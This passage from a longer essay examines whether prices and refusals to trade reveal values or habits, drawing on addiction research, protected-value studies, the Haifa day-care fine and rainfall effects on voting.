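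*Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* (Ersche, 2024) defends the theory that drug-taking can turn from a choice into a habit and then into a compulsion. It responds to *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2024), which argued that compulsion as researchers define it in animals does not fully capture what doctors see in patients. Ersche replies that addicts can reflect on what they do, know the harm and intend to stop, but weakened self-control leaves them prone to use the drug when something reminds them of it. Only about 15–20% of drug users are thought to become addicted, so a theory about that minority does not predict that drug users in general will act from habit. Ersche also cites several studies that link stronger habits to more severe addiction, and objects that critics of the theory have relied on Hogarth's qualitative comparison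 of studies instead of quantitative meta-analyses.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Ersche accepts that people may take a drug as a deliberate goal when an unexpected opportunity arises, and from habit when they always take it in the same place. Either way, the drug-taking can get out of control. The two sides therefore disagree about how much each process contributes, which a high price does not settle.

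The price somebody will pay for a drug indicates how addicted they are. Hogarth and Field count 85 studies in which more dependent people had greater demand for their drug. They also list 27 studies in which people chose between a drug and another reward, and in every one the more dependent people chose the drug more often. If willingness to pay measured the strength of a value, the most severely addicted people would hold the strongest values.

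Even if Hogarth is right that drug-taking is goal-directed, addicts may not value the drug in the sense used here. A goal-directed act depends on what the person currently expects from it, and that expectation can change within minutes. In one experiment Hogarth describes, smokers who had just smoked their fill chose tobacco less often if the researchers then put them in a good mood. Those whose mood the researchers managed to worsen chose it more often than before. Watson's test is meant to identify what people would defend when calm, and the price someone pays for a drug on a miserable evening may be poor evidence of that.

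### Two addicts with the same demand curve

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two addicts who have the same physical craving and both take the drug. The unwilling addict hates being addicted and struggles against the craving, but always fails. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade.

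For Frankfurt, the willing addict and the unwilling addict both want the drug but differ in their second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. The willing addict wants his desire for the drug to move him to act, while the unwilling addict wants to be moved by his desire to abstain. If each would keep this view on reflection, the willing addict values taking the drug and the unwilling addict does not.

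An observer cannot tell from what a particular addict will pay whether he is willing or unwilling, although unwilling addicts may pay less on average because they have a reason to hold back. Suppose the willing addict wants a dose enough to pay €30 for it. The unwilling addict has a stronger craving, worth €50, but his wish to abstain counts for €20 against it, so he too will pay up to €30. If they are equally sensitive to price, their demand curves are identical, because the unwilling addict's stronger craving makes up for the lack of a value, much as a habit made up for a weaker value in the case of agents A and B.

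### A second price

The two addicts disagree about the craving, not the drug, so the obvious way to fix the test is to put a price on the craving. We could ask each of them how much he would pay for a pill that permanently and painlessly removes it.

Frankfurt also described an addict who has no view about his own desires and simply acts on whichever is strongest. He called such a creature a wanton. If all three get the drug free and it does them no harm, their answers should differ:

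| Addict | Most he would pay for a dose | What he would pay for the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | €30 | Something |
| Wanton | €30 | Nothing |
| Willing | €30 | Nothing, and he would pay to avoid taking it |

The condition that the drug is free and harmless matters because a smoker who spends €4,000 a year on cigarettes might pay hundreds for the pill just to save money, even if she loves smoking. Many smokers who regret starting might also be happy to continue if cigarettes were cheap and did not cause cancer, because they object to the cost and the illness and perhaps not to the desire.

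The pill also has to remove only the desire. People with type 1 diabetes would pay a great deal to stop needing insulin. But they would refuse a pill that removed only their wish to inject it, because going without insulin would be dangerous.

No such pill exists, but people can pay to restrict their own future choices. Someone who expects to give in to temptation might do this, but the rational addict in Becker and Murphy's model never would, because he already expects to carry out his plans.

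Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured both kinds of price in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. They studied time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, some participants could earn $50 for every hour by which they reduced their average daily use. This amounted to charging them about $2.50 for each hour they spent on these apps. Participants offered the payment cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%.

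Judging by this price alone, people seem to have valued each remaining hour at $2.50 or more. But the researchers also gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own use of each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so people had to decide in advance, and many could not override it at once. Anyone content with their use could ignore the tool. Participants who had it used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than those who didn't (about 16%), although nobody paid them to cut back. On average, they were willing to give up about $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

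These people were paying both to use their phones and to be stopped from using them. Allcott and colleagues combined the results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on the model, but it is hard to explain why people would pay to be stopped if they fully endorsed every hour they spent online.

A low willingness to pay to quit is harder to interpret. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose contents they would lose unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, though the offer raised the share who passed the test by about three percentage points. Some of the 89% who declined may have wanted to quit but had no money to spare, and others may have expected to fail and lose their savings.

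People may also refuse to pay because they are unaware of the problem. Suppose a woman's excessive phone use over the next month will do her harm that she would value at €40 when calm, and a strict limit would prevent all of it. If she foresees all of her overuse, she should pay up to €40 for the limit. If she expects only a quarter of it, she should pay at most €10. If she expects none, she should pay nothing, which is the same answer that someone who endorses every minute of her phone use would give. The participants in *Digital Addiction* repeatedly underestimated how much they would use their phones, so the $4.20 probably understates how much they had to gain.

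People may also accept a commitment contract without wanting to bind themselves. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered gym members one contract that paid them only if they went to the gym often enough, and another that paid only if they went rarely enough. Many people accepted both. They can hardly have wanted to bind themselves in both directions, so some acceptances must reflect confusion or a wish to please the researchers. The second price, which is what people would pay to lose a desire, therefore needs a control, just as the first does. The control could be what they would pay to lose a desire they have no reason to reject, such as a liking for pears.

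A more philosophical difficulty is that the second price measures only how strongly someone wants to be rid of a desire, and that wish can itself be a product of upbringing, like the aversion to divorce in Watson's example. A man brought up to think dancing sinful might pay a great deal to stop wanting to dance, even if he now sees nothing wrong with dancing. We could ask what he would pay to lose the aversion, but the same doubt would arise about his answer.

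Finally, some people change their minds. A smoker might offer €200 for the pill on Sunday morning and refuse it even for free on Friday night. If she is calm on Sunday and has been drinking on Friday, we have a reason to trust her Sunday answer. But she may be equally calm and well informed on both days, and think on Sunday that smoking wastes years of her life and on Friday that the pleasure is worth losing them. Asking her more often would show how frequently she holds each view, but not which one reflects what she values. If she never settles on one, there may be no fact about whether she values smoking, in which case no price could reveal it.

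## What does refusal to trade at any price show?

Some people refuse to trade at any price. A vegetarian who turns down €10 to eat a sausage may also turn down €10,000. A larger offer raises the price of staying vegetarian, because she gives up more money by refusing, but her behaviour does not change. Her elasticity is zero over this range, and an observer learns only that her indifference price, if she has one, is above €10,000. This alone does not show that she values being vegetarian, because a habit can also persist as the price rises.

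### Values that people will not trade

Psychologists call such values sacred or protected. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define them as values that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They argue that protected values come from rules about what a person may do, and not only from concern about consequences. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, give the example of people who want to protect forests whatever they must give up. These people say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would not affect the company or other investors. They also tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

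*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members should not even compare it with ordinary goods. It calls exchanging something sacred for something ordinary a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred things a tragic trade-off. Communities differ in what they hold sacred. When Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling votes, body organs and adoption rights, the liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but the libertarians hardly minded.

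In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. Some read that he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on equipment and doctors' salaries. Others read that he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and thought for a long time. Participants rated his decision on several seven-point scales, and the researchers combined the ratings into a measure of outrage.

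Outrage averaged 1.5 when Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money and 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought, so participants condemned him for having seriously considered the alternative. When he had to choose between two boys, long thought improved his reputation, and outrage fell from about 4.4 to 3.2.

The story combined slowness with difficulty, so participants may have objected mainly because Robert was tempted. Either way, someone who holds a sacred value has a reason to refuse money without weighing the offer. A quick refusal is therefore poor evidence of a habit, and a slow one may mean the person holds the value less firmly.

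### Putting a price on a friend

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some refusals are part of the thing a person is refusing to sell. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs the argument and illustrates it with a billionaire who offers her $1 million to end her friendship with Eve:

1. A friend would refuse the money and resent the suggestion. Someone who would not is incapable of friendship.
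2. The refusal and resentment express a high regard for friendship, so they must rest on a belief about how friendship compares with money.
3. The belief can't be that friendship is worth less than money or exactly as much, since neither would express high regard.
4. Nor can it be that friendship is worth more, because then a friend should be glad to buy another friendship for $99.99, and friends are not willing to do that.
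5. So friends must believe that friendship and money cannot be compared.

If Raz is right, a price test goes wrong in two ways. An observer who raises the offer to $10 million and gets another refusal will record a very high price, when there is no price. And someone who begins to work out what Eve is worth to them has already stopped treating her as a friend, so the test can damage what it was meant to measure. Tetlock and colleagues, who draw on Raz, write that "to compare is to destroy".

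Chang rejects the conclusion. A person who thinks that Eve's friendship is worth more than a dollar can surely still be her friend. Chang also imagines someone who has never considered whether friendship and money are comparable. That person's answer might depend on which philosophical argument convinced them, and it would be odd if that decided whether they had ever had friends. Step 4 is doubtful too, since people may decline to buy friends because a companion who has to be paid is not a friend.

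These objections are strong, but they don't refute the first step. If refusing the billionaire is part of being a friend, a good friend will refuse whether or not friendship and money can be compared, so we can't tell from the refusal how much the friendship is worth.

Raz also noticed that many people who would never take cash to end a friendship will move to a distant city for a better-paid job, knowing the friendship may not survive. He thought taking the cash would show disrespect for the friend, while taking the job need not, because friendship and work are both parts of a life and people may balance them in their own way.

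### Money and apologies in a peace deal

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people respond when money is added to a trade they consider taboo. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. All opposed compromise on the issues in question, but only some refused it no matter how much it benefited their people. This group, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

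Each participant reacted to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One set for settlers and one for students went as follows:

| Version | Settlers | Palestinian students |
|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | Palestinians get a state but give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem |
| With money | The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel also pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years |
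| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return | Israel also declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to add nothing of practical value. For example, the basic deal for settlers already kept refugees out of Israel, so giving up the claim to return would not change who lived there.

The money reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who opposed compromise but were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. A symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists, roughly halving the odds that the students among them would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that the refugees among them would say they felt joy at hearing of a suicide attack. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so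 greater hope of peace is unlikely to explain the change.

The settlers showed the same pattern as the Palestinian students, although their money would have come from the United States. Being insulted by an adversary's offer of money may therefore explain the students' reaction, but not the settlers'. In some versions, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash, and this also backfired.

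The experiment used only hypothetical deals, and participants reported their feelings and support for violence without having to accept or reject anything. Ginges and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction. They could not randomly assign people to be absolutists, so some other difference between the groups may explain why they reacted differently to money.

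### Elasticity depends on the currency

If a peace deal includes an extra $1 billion a year, people give up more by refusing it, so opposition should fall. It did fall among non-absolutists, but it rose among absolutists. A symbolic concession also gives people more to lose by refusing, and it reduced absolutists' opposition. An observer who tested only one of these offers would have judged absolutists either immovable or fairly flexible, depending on which offer it was.

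A person's elasticity for a behaviour therefore depends on the kind of incentive, such as money or an apology, even over a fixed range of prices. We can't calculate how much the elasticity differs between the two, because nobody can say by what percentage an apology raises the price of refusing, but we can compare whether each makes the person more or less likely to refuse.

*What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values, gives a likely reason for such refusals, which is that people typically treat a trade as taboo when it requires them to express something such as freedom in an unfamiliar unit such as dollars. Payment can also change what an act means, as some Israeli day-care centres found when they fined parents for arriving late. In Robert's case, participants accepted that he might have to give up one boy's life to save another's, but were outraged when he gave up the boy's life for a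 million dollars' worth of equipment and salaries.

The cyclist's colleague might also refuse €500 to give up a day's cycling, but he might give it up for his daughter's school play. To find out how strongly he is attached to cycling, an observer would need to offer him other things he cares about as well as money.

### Selling one's beliefs for real money

Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, but *The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) paid people to contradict themselves. 43 adults chose between 62 pairs of statements, on topics ranging from whether they drank Coke or Pepsi to whether they believed in God or would kill an innocent person. For each answer, they could then name a minimum selling price between $1 and $100 or refuse to sell. Two ten-sided dice set the offer, and if it beat the minimum, the answer was sold. At the end, participants signed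 a list of their answers, with every sold answer reversed.

Signing did not commit participants to anything, so anyone who wanted only money should have sold every answer. On average, they offered to sell 59% of their answers. They usually either asked for $1 or refused to sell, and rarely named a higher price. When 28 of them answered the questions again 6 to 14 months later, they gave the same answer to 96% of the items they had refused to sell. They said they had based 73% of these answers on what was right or wrong, compared with 28% of the answers they had been willing to sell.

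The prices were lower than they looked because participants received the average across all their answers, sold and unsold, so any one answer could add at most $100/62, or about $1.61. Berns and colleagues acknowledge that this made each answer worth little, although they instructed participants to think in terms of $1 to $100. They argue that a higher limit would have made no difference, because fewer and fewer people named prices as the amounts approached $100. But someone with a price of $10,000 would also have refused to sell, and the prices named below $100 are little evidence of how many such people there were.

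Before they heard about the auction, 32 participants had read the statements in a brain scanner. Two areas on the left side of the brain were more active when they read statements they later refused to sell. One was the temporoparietal junction, which was also more active when people made choices they later said were based on right and wrong. The other was the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules from memory. Berns and colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules rather than calculating their costs and benefits.

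### From a brain area to a process

One brain area can take part in many kinds of thinking, so activity there is weak evidence of any one of them. Suppose the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is active in 80% of tasks that require people to retrieve a rule and in 40% of tasks that don't. If we started out thinking a task was equally likely to be of either kind, seeing the area active would raise the probability of rule retrieval only from 50% to 67%. These figures are invented, but researchers have long associated the area with language, and the participants were reading sentences, so its activity could reflect reading instead.

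Berns and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The difference in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex remained when they excluded statements about illegal acts, and their results changed little when they allowed for the length of a statement or how many associations its words had. However, they scanned people reading the statements, so the scans cannot show what happened when people refused money. The orbitofrontal cortex was more active in choices that people explained by costs and benefits, but it responded no differently to the statements they refused to sell. This lack of a difference is not strong evidence that nobody was calculating, especially with data from only 31 people.

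A later study, *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, scanned supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda as they rated how willing they were to fight and die for various causes. Activity was lower for sacred values in several areas, including the inferior frontal gyrus, which largely overlaps with the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and political identity, interprets the lower activity as consistent with less weighing of costs and benefits. So researchers have taken both more and less activity in much the same region as signs that people were not weighing costs and benefits. The tasks differed, which may explain the contrast, but the contrast still shows that these interpretations depend only loosely on the scans.

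The supporters also rated sacred values faster, taking 4.7 seconds compared with 5.5. But their ratings averaged 6.6 out of 7, and choosing the top of a scale may simply be quicker than choosing a point in the middle.

People's words and actions are better evidence than the scans. They gave the same answers months later, explained them in terms of right and wrong, and rarely named a price between the extremes. This looks more like following a stored rule than weighing what each answer is worth. But a stored rule can still express a value, as the colleague's cycling would if he had decided long ago to cycle for the sake of the climate.

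### How firm are the refusals?

Many people who say they would never make a trade haven't thought about it for long. Baron and Leshner asked people whether any benefit could justify harms such as causing fish species to go extinct. Some participants then had to imagine benefits that would justify half of these harms. Afterwards, the share of harms that they said no benefit could justify fell from 48% to 34% in that half, but barely changed in the other half, going from 46% to 47%.

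In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a new type of wheat that might, for instance, halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries but drive a wild plant to extinction. Some took an absolute position, saying that they could accept the wheat only if it did no harm, or not even then. In these cases, when the benefit was certain, people approved the wheat about 8% of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten, and 43% of the time if it was one in ten million.

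A value that outranks every benefit should rule out even a tiny risk. Baron and Leshner point out, however, that people may treat a risk of one in ten million as zero. They therefore also varied the amount of harm, from one instance to 125. People with protected values were about as sensitive to the amount as people without them. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

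The evidence supports this only in part. Another group, offered a range of qualified answers, still said 38% of the time that they could not imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. The participants were also mostly students answering questionnaires, who lost as little by giving way as by refusing. Baron and Leshner say that their results do not bear on how people actually behave. Ginges and colleagues, by contrast, questioned people about a conflict that shaped their lives, and found that larger benefits made absolutists more hostile.

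Rewording a trade can also change people's minds. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. Robert could say that the $1 million would buy equipment that saves other children, which would turn a choice between a child and money into a choice between children. People who accept this are not necessarily inconsistent, since they may have objected only to weighing Johnny's life against money. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found, however, that framing strongly affected the choices of people with few protected values, but not those of people with strong ones.

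### Four reasons for a flat response

Suppose four vegetarians have each refused €10, €100 and €10,000 to eat a sausage. The first thinks that sparing an animal matters more than any amount of money. The philosopher James Griffin called this "trumping". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that when one value trumps another, any amount of the first, however small, is worth more than any amount of the second. The second vegetarian would eat the sausage for €100,000. The third will not let anyone pay her to change what she eats. The fourth follows a rule from her parents, who never ate sausages, and she has never asked herself why she follows it.

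More money would eventually move the second vegetarian, but an observer could run out of it first. Four other changes should reveal more:

| Change | Strict priority | High price | Refusal to take part | Unthinking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 for a one-in-1,000 chance of having to eat the sausage | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| €10,000 for a sausage made without harming animals | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
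| A well-paid job at a remote base with only meat to eat | Refuses | Accepts if the pay is high enough | May accept | Refuses |
| Time to think about why she refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses €10,000 | Still refuses | May change her mind |

Accepting a small risk of having to do something is the clearest sign that a person has a high price for doing it. If the second vegetarian would take €100 for a one-in-1,000 chance of having to eat the sausage, her price for eating it is about €100,000, assuming she weighs risks in proportion to their probability. If the risk is so small that she treats it as zero, a strict priority will look like a high price.

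Refusing that small risk while accepting the harmless sausage shows a strict priority. The first vegetarian is willing to take money whenever no animal suffers. Very few people can apply such a priority to everything they do, because they would have to spend all their money on the one thing they put first.

The third vegetarian resembles Raz's friend, who refuses the billionaire but takes the job in another city. She may give up as much of her vegetarianism for a salary as the bribe would have required, but nobody is paying her to give it up. She may also get angrier as the offers rise, as Ginges's absolutists did. Surveys should let such people decline to answer. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that forcing people to choose when their own priorities conflict can produce arbitrary answers. In their simulations, letting people say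 they could not decide greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

If the fourth vegetarian thinks about her refusal, finds no reason for it and gives it up, it did not express a value. But a person can have a good reason to follow a rule without exceptions. In the experiment with qualified answers, people said 9% of the time that exceptions exist but are so hard to recognise that it is best never to make one. Someone who thinks this may refuse as quickly as the fourth vegetarian, but can give a reason.

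People may refuse for several of these reasons at once, and the order of the questions matters. When Tetlock and colleagues asked liberal and conservative students to help campaign against the sale of adoption rights, those who had just judged a list of taboo trades were more willing to help than those who had not (about 5.6 versus 4.4 on a seven-point scale). Offering the vegetarian €10,000 first may therefore make her refuse a small risk or a well-paid job that she would otherwise have accepted, so the cash offer should come last.

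## What happens after a temporary cost is removed?

The after-effects of an offer can spoil a survey, but an observer can also use them by raising the cost of a behaviour for a while, returning it to its original level, and seeing whether the behaviour resumes.

Suppose the city raises the cyclist's toll from €2 to €8 for a month, and she takes the bus. Then the toll goes back to €2. If she rode because of something she values, she has the same reason to ride as before, and we would expect her back on the bridge within days. If she rode from habit, the month may have weakened that habit or given her a new habit of taking the bus. In Miller and colleagues' model, 20 mornings on the bus reduce a habit strength of 0.95 to about 0.34. Unlike moving house, the toll weakens the habit while leaving the hall, the bicycle and the alarm in place.

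The design can separate agent A (a value of 4 and no habit) from agent B (a value of 1 and a habit of 3), although their choices matched at every price. Suppose that a period at a price of 8 reduces B's habit to 1:

| Stage | Price | A keeps the behaviour | B keeps the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Price goes up | 8 | 2% | 2% |
| Price comes down again | 2 | 88% | 50% |

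B's habit will strengthen again each time B repeats the behaviour, so the first few days after the return to the old price matter most. The test also works only if the higher price stops the behaviour. The cyclist's colleague rides whatever the toll is, so he never interrupts his routine, and the observer learns nothing from lowering the toll again.

Even a prompt return is only moderate evidence of a value, because a short interruption may leave a habit largely intact. In Miller's model, habit strength is still 0.74 after five mornings on the bus. Failure to return is also ambiguous, because the cyclist may not have noticed that the toll came down, just as many employees in Handel's study stayed in health plans that had become worse.

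### Does a past choice change the next one?

Economists call behaviour state dependent when a past choice itself changes the present one. This is hard to identify because people who differ in their tastes will also repeat their choices. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, uses urns of red and black balls to explain the problem. Each person draws a ball from their own urn at every trial, and drawing red means doing the behaviour being studied, such as going out to work.

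Suppose each person draws balls from their own urn, putting each ball back before drawing again. Half the urns are 90% red and 10% black, and the other half are 10% red and 90% black. Someone who has just drawn red will draw red again 82% of the time, compared with 18% for someone who has just drawn black. One draw predicts the next well, although no draw has changed any urn. Now suppose all the urns start out the same, and anyone who draws a red ball has more red balls added to their urn. Drawing red then makes red more likely next time, which is true state dependence.

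Heckman adds a case in which some of the balls are replaced at random after every trial, whatever the person drew. This represents tastes that drift. If the cyclist loses interest in the climate during the month of the high toll, she may not return to her bicycle, but the toll won't be the reason. A comparison group that never faced the higher toll would show how much drift to expect.

Mistaking differences between people for state dependence can lead to large errors. Heckman studied whether having worked recently made married women more likely to work now. For women past their childbearing years, the estimated effect was 0.136 when the model allowed for lasting differences between them and 1.46, more than ten times as large, when it did not. For women aged 30 to 44, the effect was not clearly different from zero once the model allowed for these differences. Even true state dependence need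 not come from habit, since a woman who has worked may have gained skills that raise her pay in her next job.

A temporary discount helps separate habit from taste because it changes what people choose for a reason unrelated to their tastes. Suppose a household switches from its usual brand of margarine to another because the other is discounted. Once the discount ends, a household guided only by taste should return to its usual brand. If past purchases also shape its habits (state dependence), it is more likely to buy the second brand than it would have been without the discount.

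Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) applied this reasoning to packaged groceries in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*. Shoppers still tended to repeat their last choice after the researchers allowed flexibly for differences in taste, and changes in taste over time did not explain it. The possible explanations they considered include that buying a brand makes people like it more, that people avoid the effort of searching, and that people learn about a brand by using it.

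When people stock up on bottled water before a hurricane, shops run out and households have to buy brands they would not normally choose. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, found that purchases went straight back to their earlier pattern after the storm. They could not reject the hypothesis that the unusual purchase had no effect on later ones, in contrast to results from the usual method, which relies on temporary discounts. One reason may be that shoppers choose whether to take up a discount, and those who do may already have liked the brand somewhat, whereas households facing an empty shelf have less choice.

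The hurricanes test whether buying something else once or twice changes what shoppers buy later. They do not show that shoppers value their usual brand, because a habit could also survive a storm. In Miller's model, a single different choice would barely weaken a strong habit, such as a routine built up over hundreds of shopping trips.

Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, prove that records of choices alone can never show that past purchases affect later ones. They therefore add assumptions about how shoppers behave, and conclude that loyalty created by past purchases accounts for between 10.8% and 72.2% of choices across the kinds of goods they studied.

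### Finding a better route

In February 2014, a strike on the London Underground forced many commuters to try new routes to work. In *The upside of London Tube strikes* (2015), Larcom, Rauch and Willems report that about one in 20 of them kept their new route after the strike ended. By the reasoning so far, an observer might conclude that those who switched had taken their old route out of habit, and that the rest preferred theirs.

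Many of the commuters who switched routes for good after the strike had probably discovered that their old route was slower than it looked on the Underground map, which distorts distances more in some areas than others. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2017) shows that the lasting change was greater among commuters who lived where the map is more distorted. It is hard to see why the map's accuracy should matter if the strike had merely broken a routine. Those who switched presumably wanted a quick journey both before and after the strike, and only their beliefs about how to get one had changed.

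Habit may still have helped keep commuters on a poor route for so long. Someone who takes the same train every morning without thinking is unlikely to compare it with others. But not every commuter who did not return to their old route is evidence of habit, because a careful planner with an inaccurate map would have done the same.

An observer could rule out learning as an explanation by providing the information before raising the cost. Transport staff could have given commuters accurate journey times a month before the strike, so that everyone who wanted to switch for that reason had time to do so. Similarly, the cyclist could spend a week on the bus while the toll is still €2. If she goes back to her bicycle after that week, but stays on the bus after the month at €8, discovering that the bus is comfortable can hardly be why she stayed.

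### A fine that changed the rules

If a price changes what an act means, removing the price may not restore the original meaning. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with the children when parents were late. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random fined parents 10 shekels per child (about $2.70, less than the price of an hour's babysitting) for arriving at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

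The averages below come from the figures that Gneezy and Rustichini give for each centre:

| Weeks | Late arrivals per week, six centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–16 (during the fine) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled when parents were fined for it and stayed high after the fine was removed. Twelve weeks of practice might help explain why parents kept arriving late, but not why they started arriving late more often when the fine was introduced.

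Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents learned from the fine that the worst they faced for being late was 10 shekels. Their contract had not specified a penalty, so some may previously have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. Lateness climbed over three or four weeks before levelling off, as it would if parents were cautiously testing whether the fine was the only penalty.

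Alternatively, parents may have regarded the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse. On this account, the fine turned it into a service they could buy, and after the fine ended they kept treating it as a service, now a free one. Gneezy and Rustichini sum this up as "once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that they cannot tell from their data which of the two accounts is correct.

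The two accounts disagree about whether the parents' punctuality expressed a value. It did if they had been punctual out of consideration for the teacher, but not if they had been punctual because they feared losing their child's place. Parents who had been considerate may have remained so after the fine but no longer thought that lateness was inconsiderate.

Another experiment by the same researchers supports the idea that payment can change how people see a task. They paid students 60 shekels to take part and asked them 50 questions from an IQ test. Students who were also promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered no extra pay. People who have just stopped paying for something may therefore see a price of zero differently from people who never paid.

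An observer could check for this by imposing the same cost without sending a message about the act. Suppose a car park outside the day-care centre, run by someone else, charged all drivers 10 shekels for leaving after ten past four. Late parents would pay the same amount as under the fine, but they would learn nothing about what the centre tolerates and would not be paying for the teacher's time. If they were late less often during the charge, and as often as before once it ended, the problem with the fine would have been its meaning. The cyclist's toll has the same weakness as the fine, because she may take an €8 charge as a sign that the city does not want bicycles on the bridge.

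### Rain on election day

Rain makes voting more costly without conveying any message about it. Fujiwara, Meng and Vogl (2016), in *Habit Formation in Voting*, used it to find out whether missing one election makes people less likely to vote in the next. They start from a standard model in which a citizen votes if

p × B + d − c > 0.

Here p is the chance that one vote decides the election, and B is how much the citizen gains if the preferred candidate wins. The term d is what the citizen gets from voting itself, such as the satisfaction of doing a duty, and c is the cost of voting, which rain increases.

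For rain on election day to work as a test, it must be unrelated to a citizen's other reasons for voting, and it must affect whether they vote next time only through whether they voted this time. A campaign urging people to vote could fail the second condition, since they may remember its message for years. Rain probably meets that condition, though Fujiwara and colleagues recognise that a miserable trip to the polls might discourage some people from voting again.

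"Habit Formation in Voting: Evidence from Rainy Elections" compares rainfall and turnout in 3,108 American counties at presidential elections from 1952 to 2012. Each millimetre of election-day rain lowered turnout by about 0.063 percentage points in that election and by 0.058 points in the next one, four years later. The preferred estimate is that a one-point fall in turnout leaves turnout about 0.9 points lower at the next presidential election, although other versions of the analysis give figures as low as 0.6. Rain on the 14 days before the election and the 14 days after it had no comparable effect on turnout in either election.

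The result has some weaknesses. It appears only when the analysis lets turnout and rainfall follow a separate trend in each county. Rain had less effect in more recent decades, and the researchers found no effect in midterm elections overall. The figures are also for counties, so they include neighbours' influence on one another. An earlier experiment that encouraged individuals to vote found that about half of the effect lasted until the next election, and Fujiwara and colleagues suggest that social influence might explain the difference.

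Fujiwara and colleagues suggest, by elimination, that voting increases d, the satisfaction people get from voting, though they admit that they cannot test this directly. Removal of non-voters from the register does not seem to explain the after-effect, because the estimate was much the same, at 0.86, in elections without automatic removals. A change in people's beliefs about whether a vote can matter does not seem to explain it either, because the after-effect was no different when the previous election had been close. If voting made people care more about who wins, the after-effect should have been larger when the next election looked likely to be close, but it was not.

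"Habit Formation in Voting: Evidence from Rainy Elections" attributes the lasting drop in turnout after a rainy election day to habit formation, but this is not a habit in the sense used here. Americans vote for president only once every four years, which leaves little opportunity for a cue to start triggering the act automatically. If the benefit people get from the act of voting includes a sense that they ought to vote, the rain may have weakened a value. A behaviour that expressed a value can therefore fail to return, because people may come to care less about something when they stop acting on it.

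To rule out a change in the value itself, an observer would have to follow individuals and ask them, before and after the interruption, whether they think people ought to vote. It would also help to track other behaviour that expresses the same value, such as going to town meetings. If someone misses a rainy election and does not vote in the next one, but still goes to the meetings and thinks voting is important, the value has probably survived and something else kept them from voting.

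A sense of duty is the obvious alternative to habit as an explanation of regular voting. Blais and Achen (2019) found that among people who feel a duty to vote, how much they care about who wins has much less influence on whether they vote. These people may value doing their part whoever wins, much as Sarah values truthfulness. By the logic of a devaluation test, their voting might still look like habit, because they vote with little regard to the outcome.

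Rain on election day could in principle help distinguish people who vote out of duty from those who vote out of habit. A person who misses an election because of a storm but considers voting a duty has the same reason to vote four years later, whereas someone who votes only out of habit may have lost the habit. Researchers would need to measure the sense of duty before the storm, since people may also come to feel a duty because they have voted.

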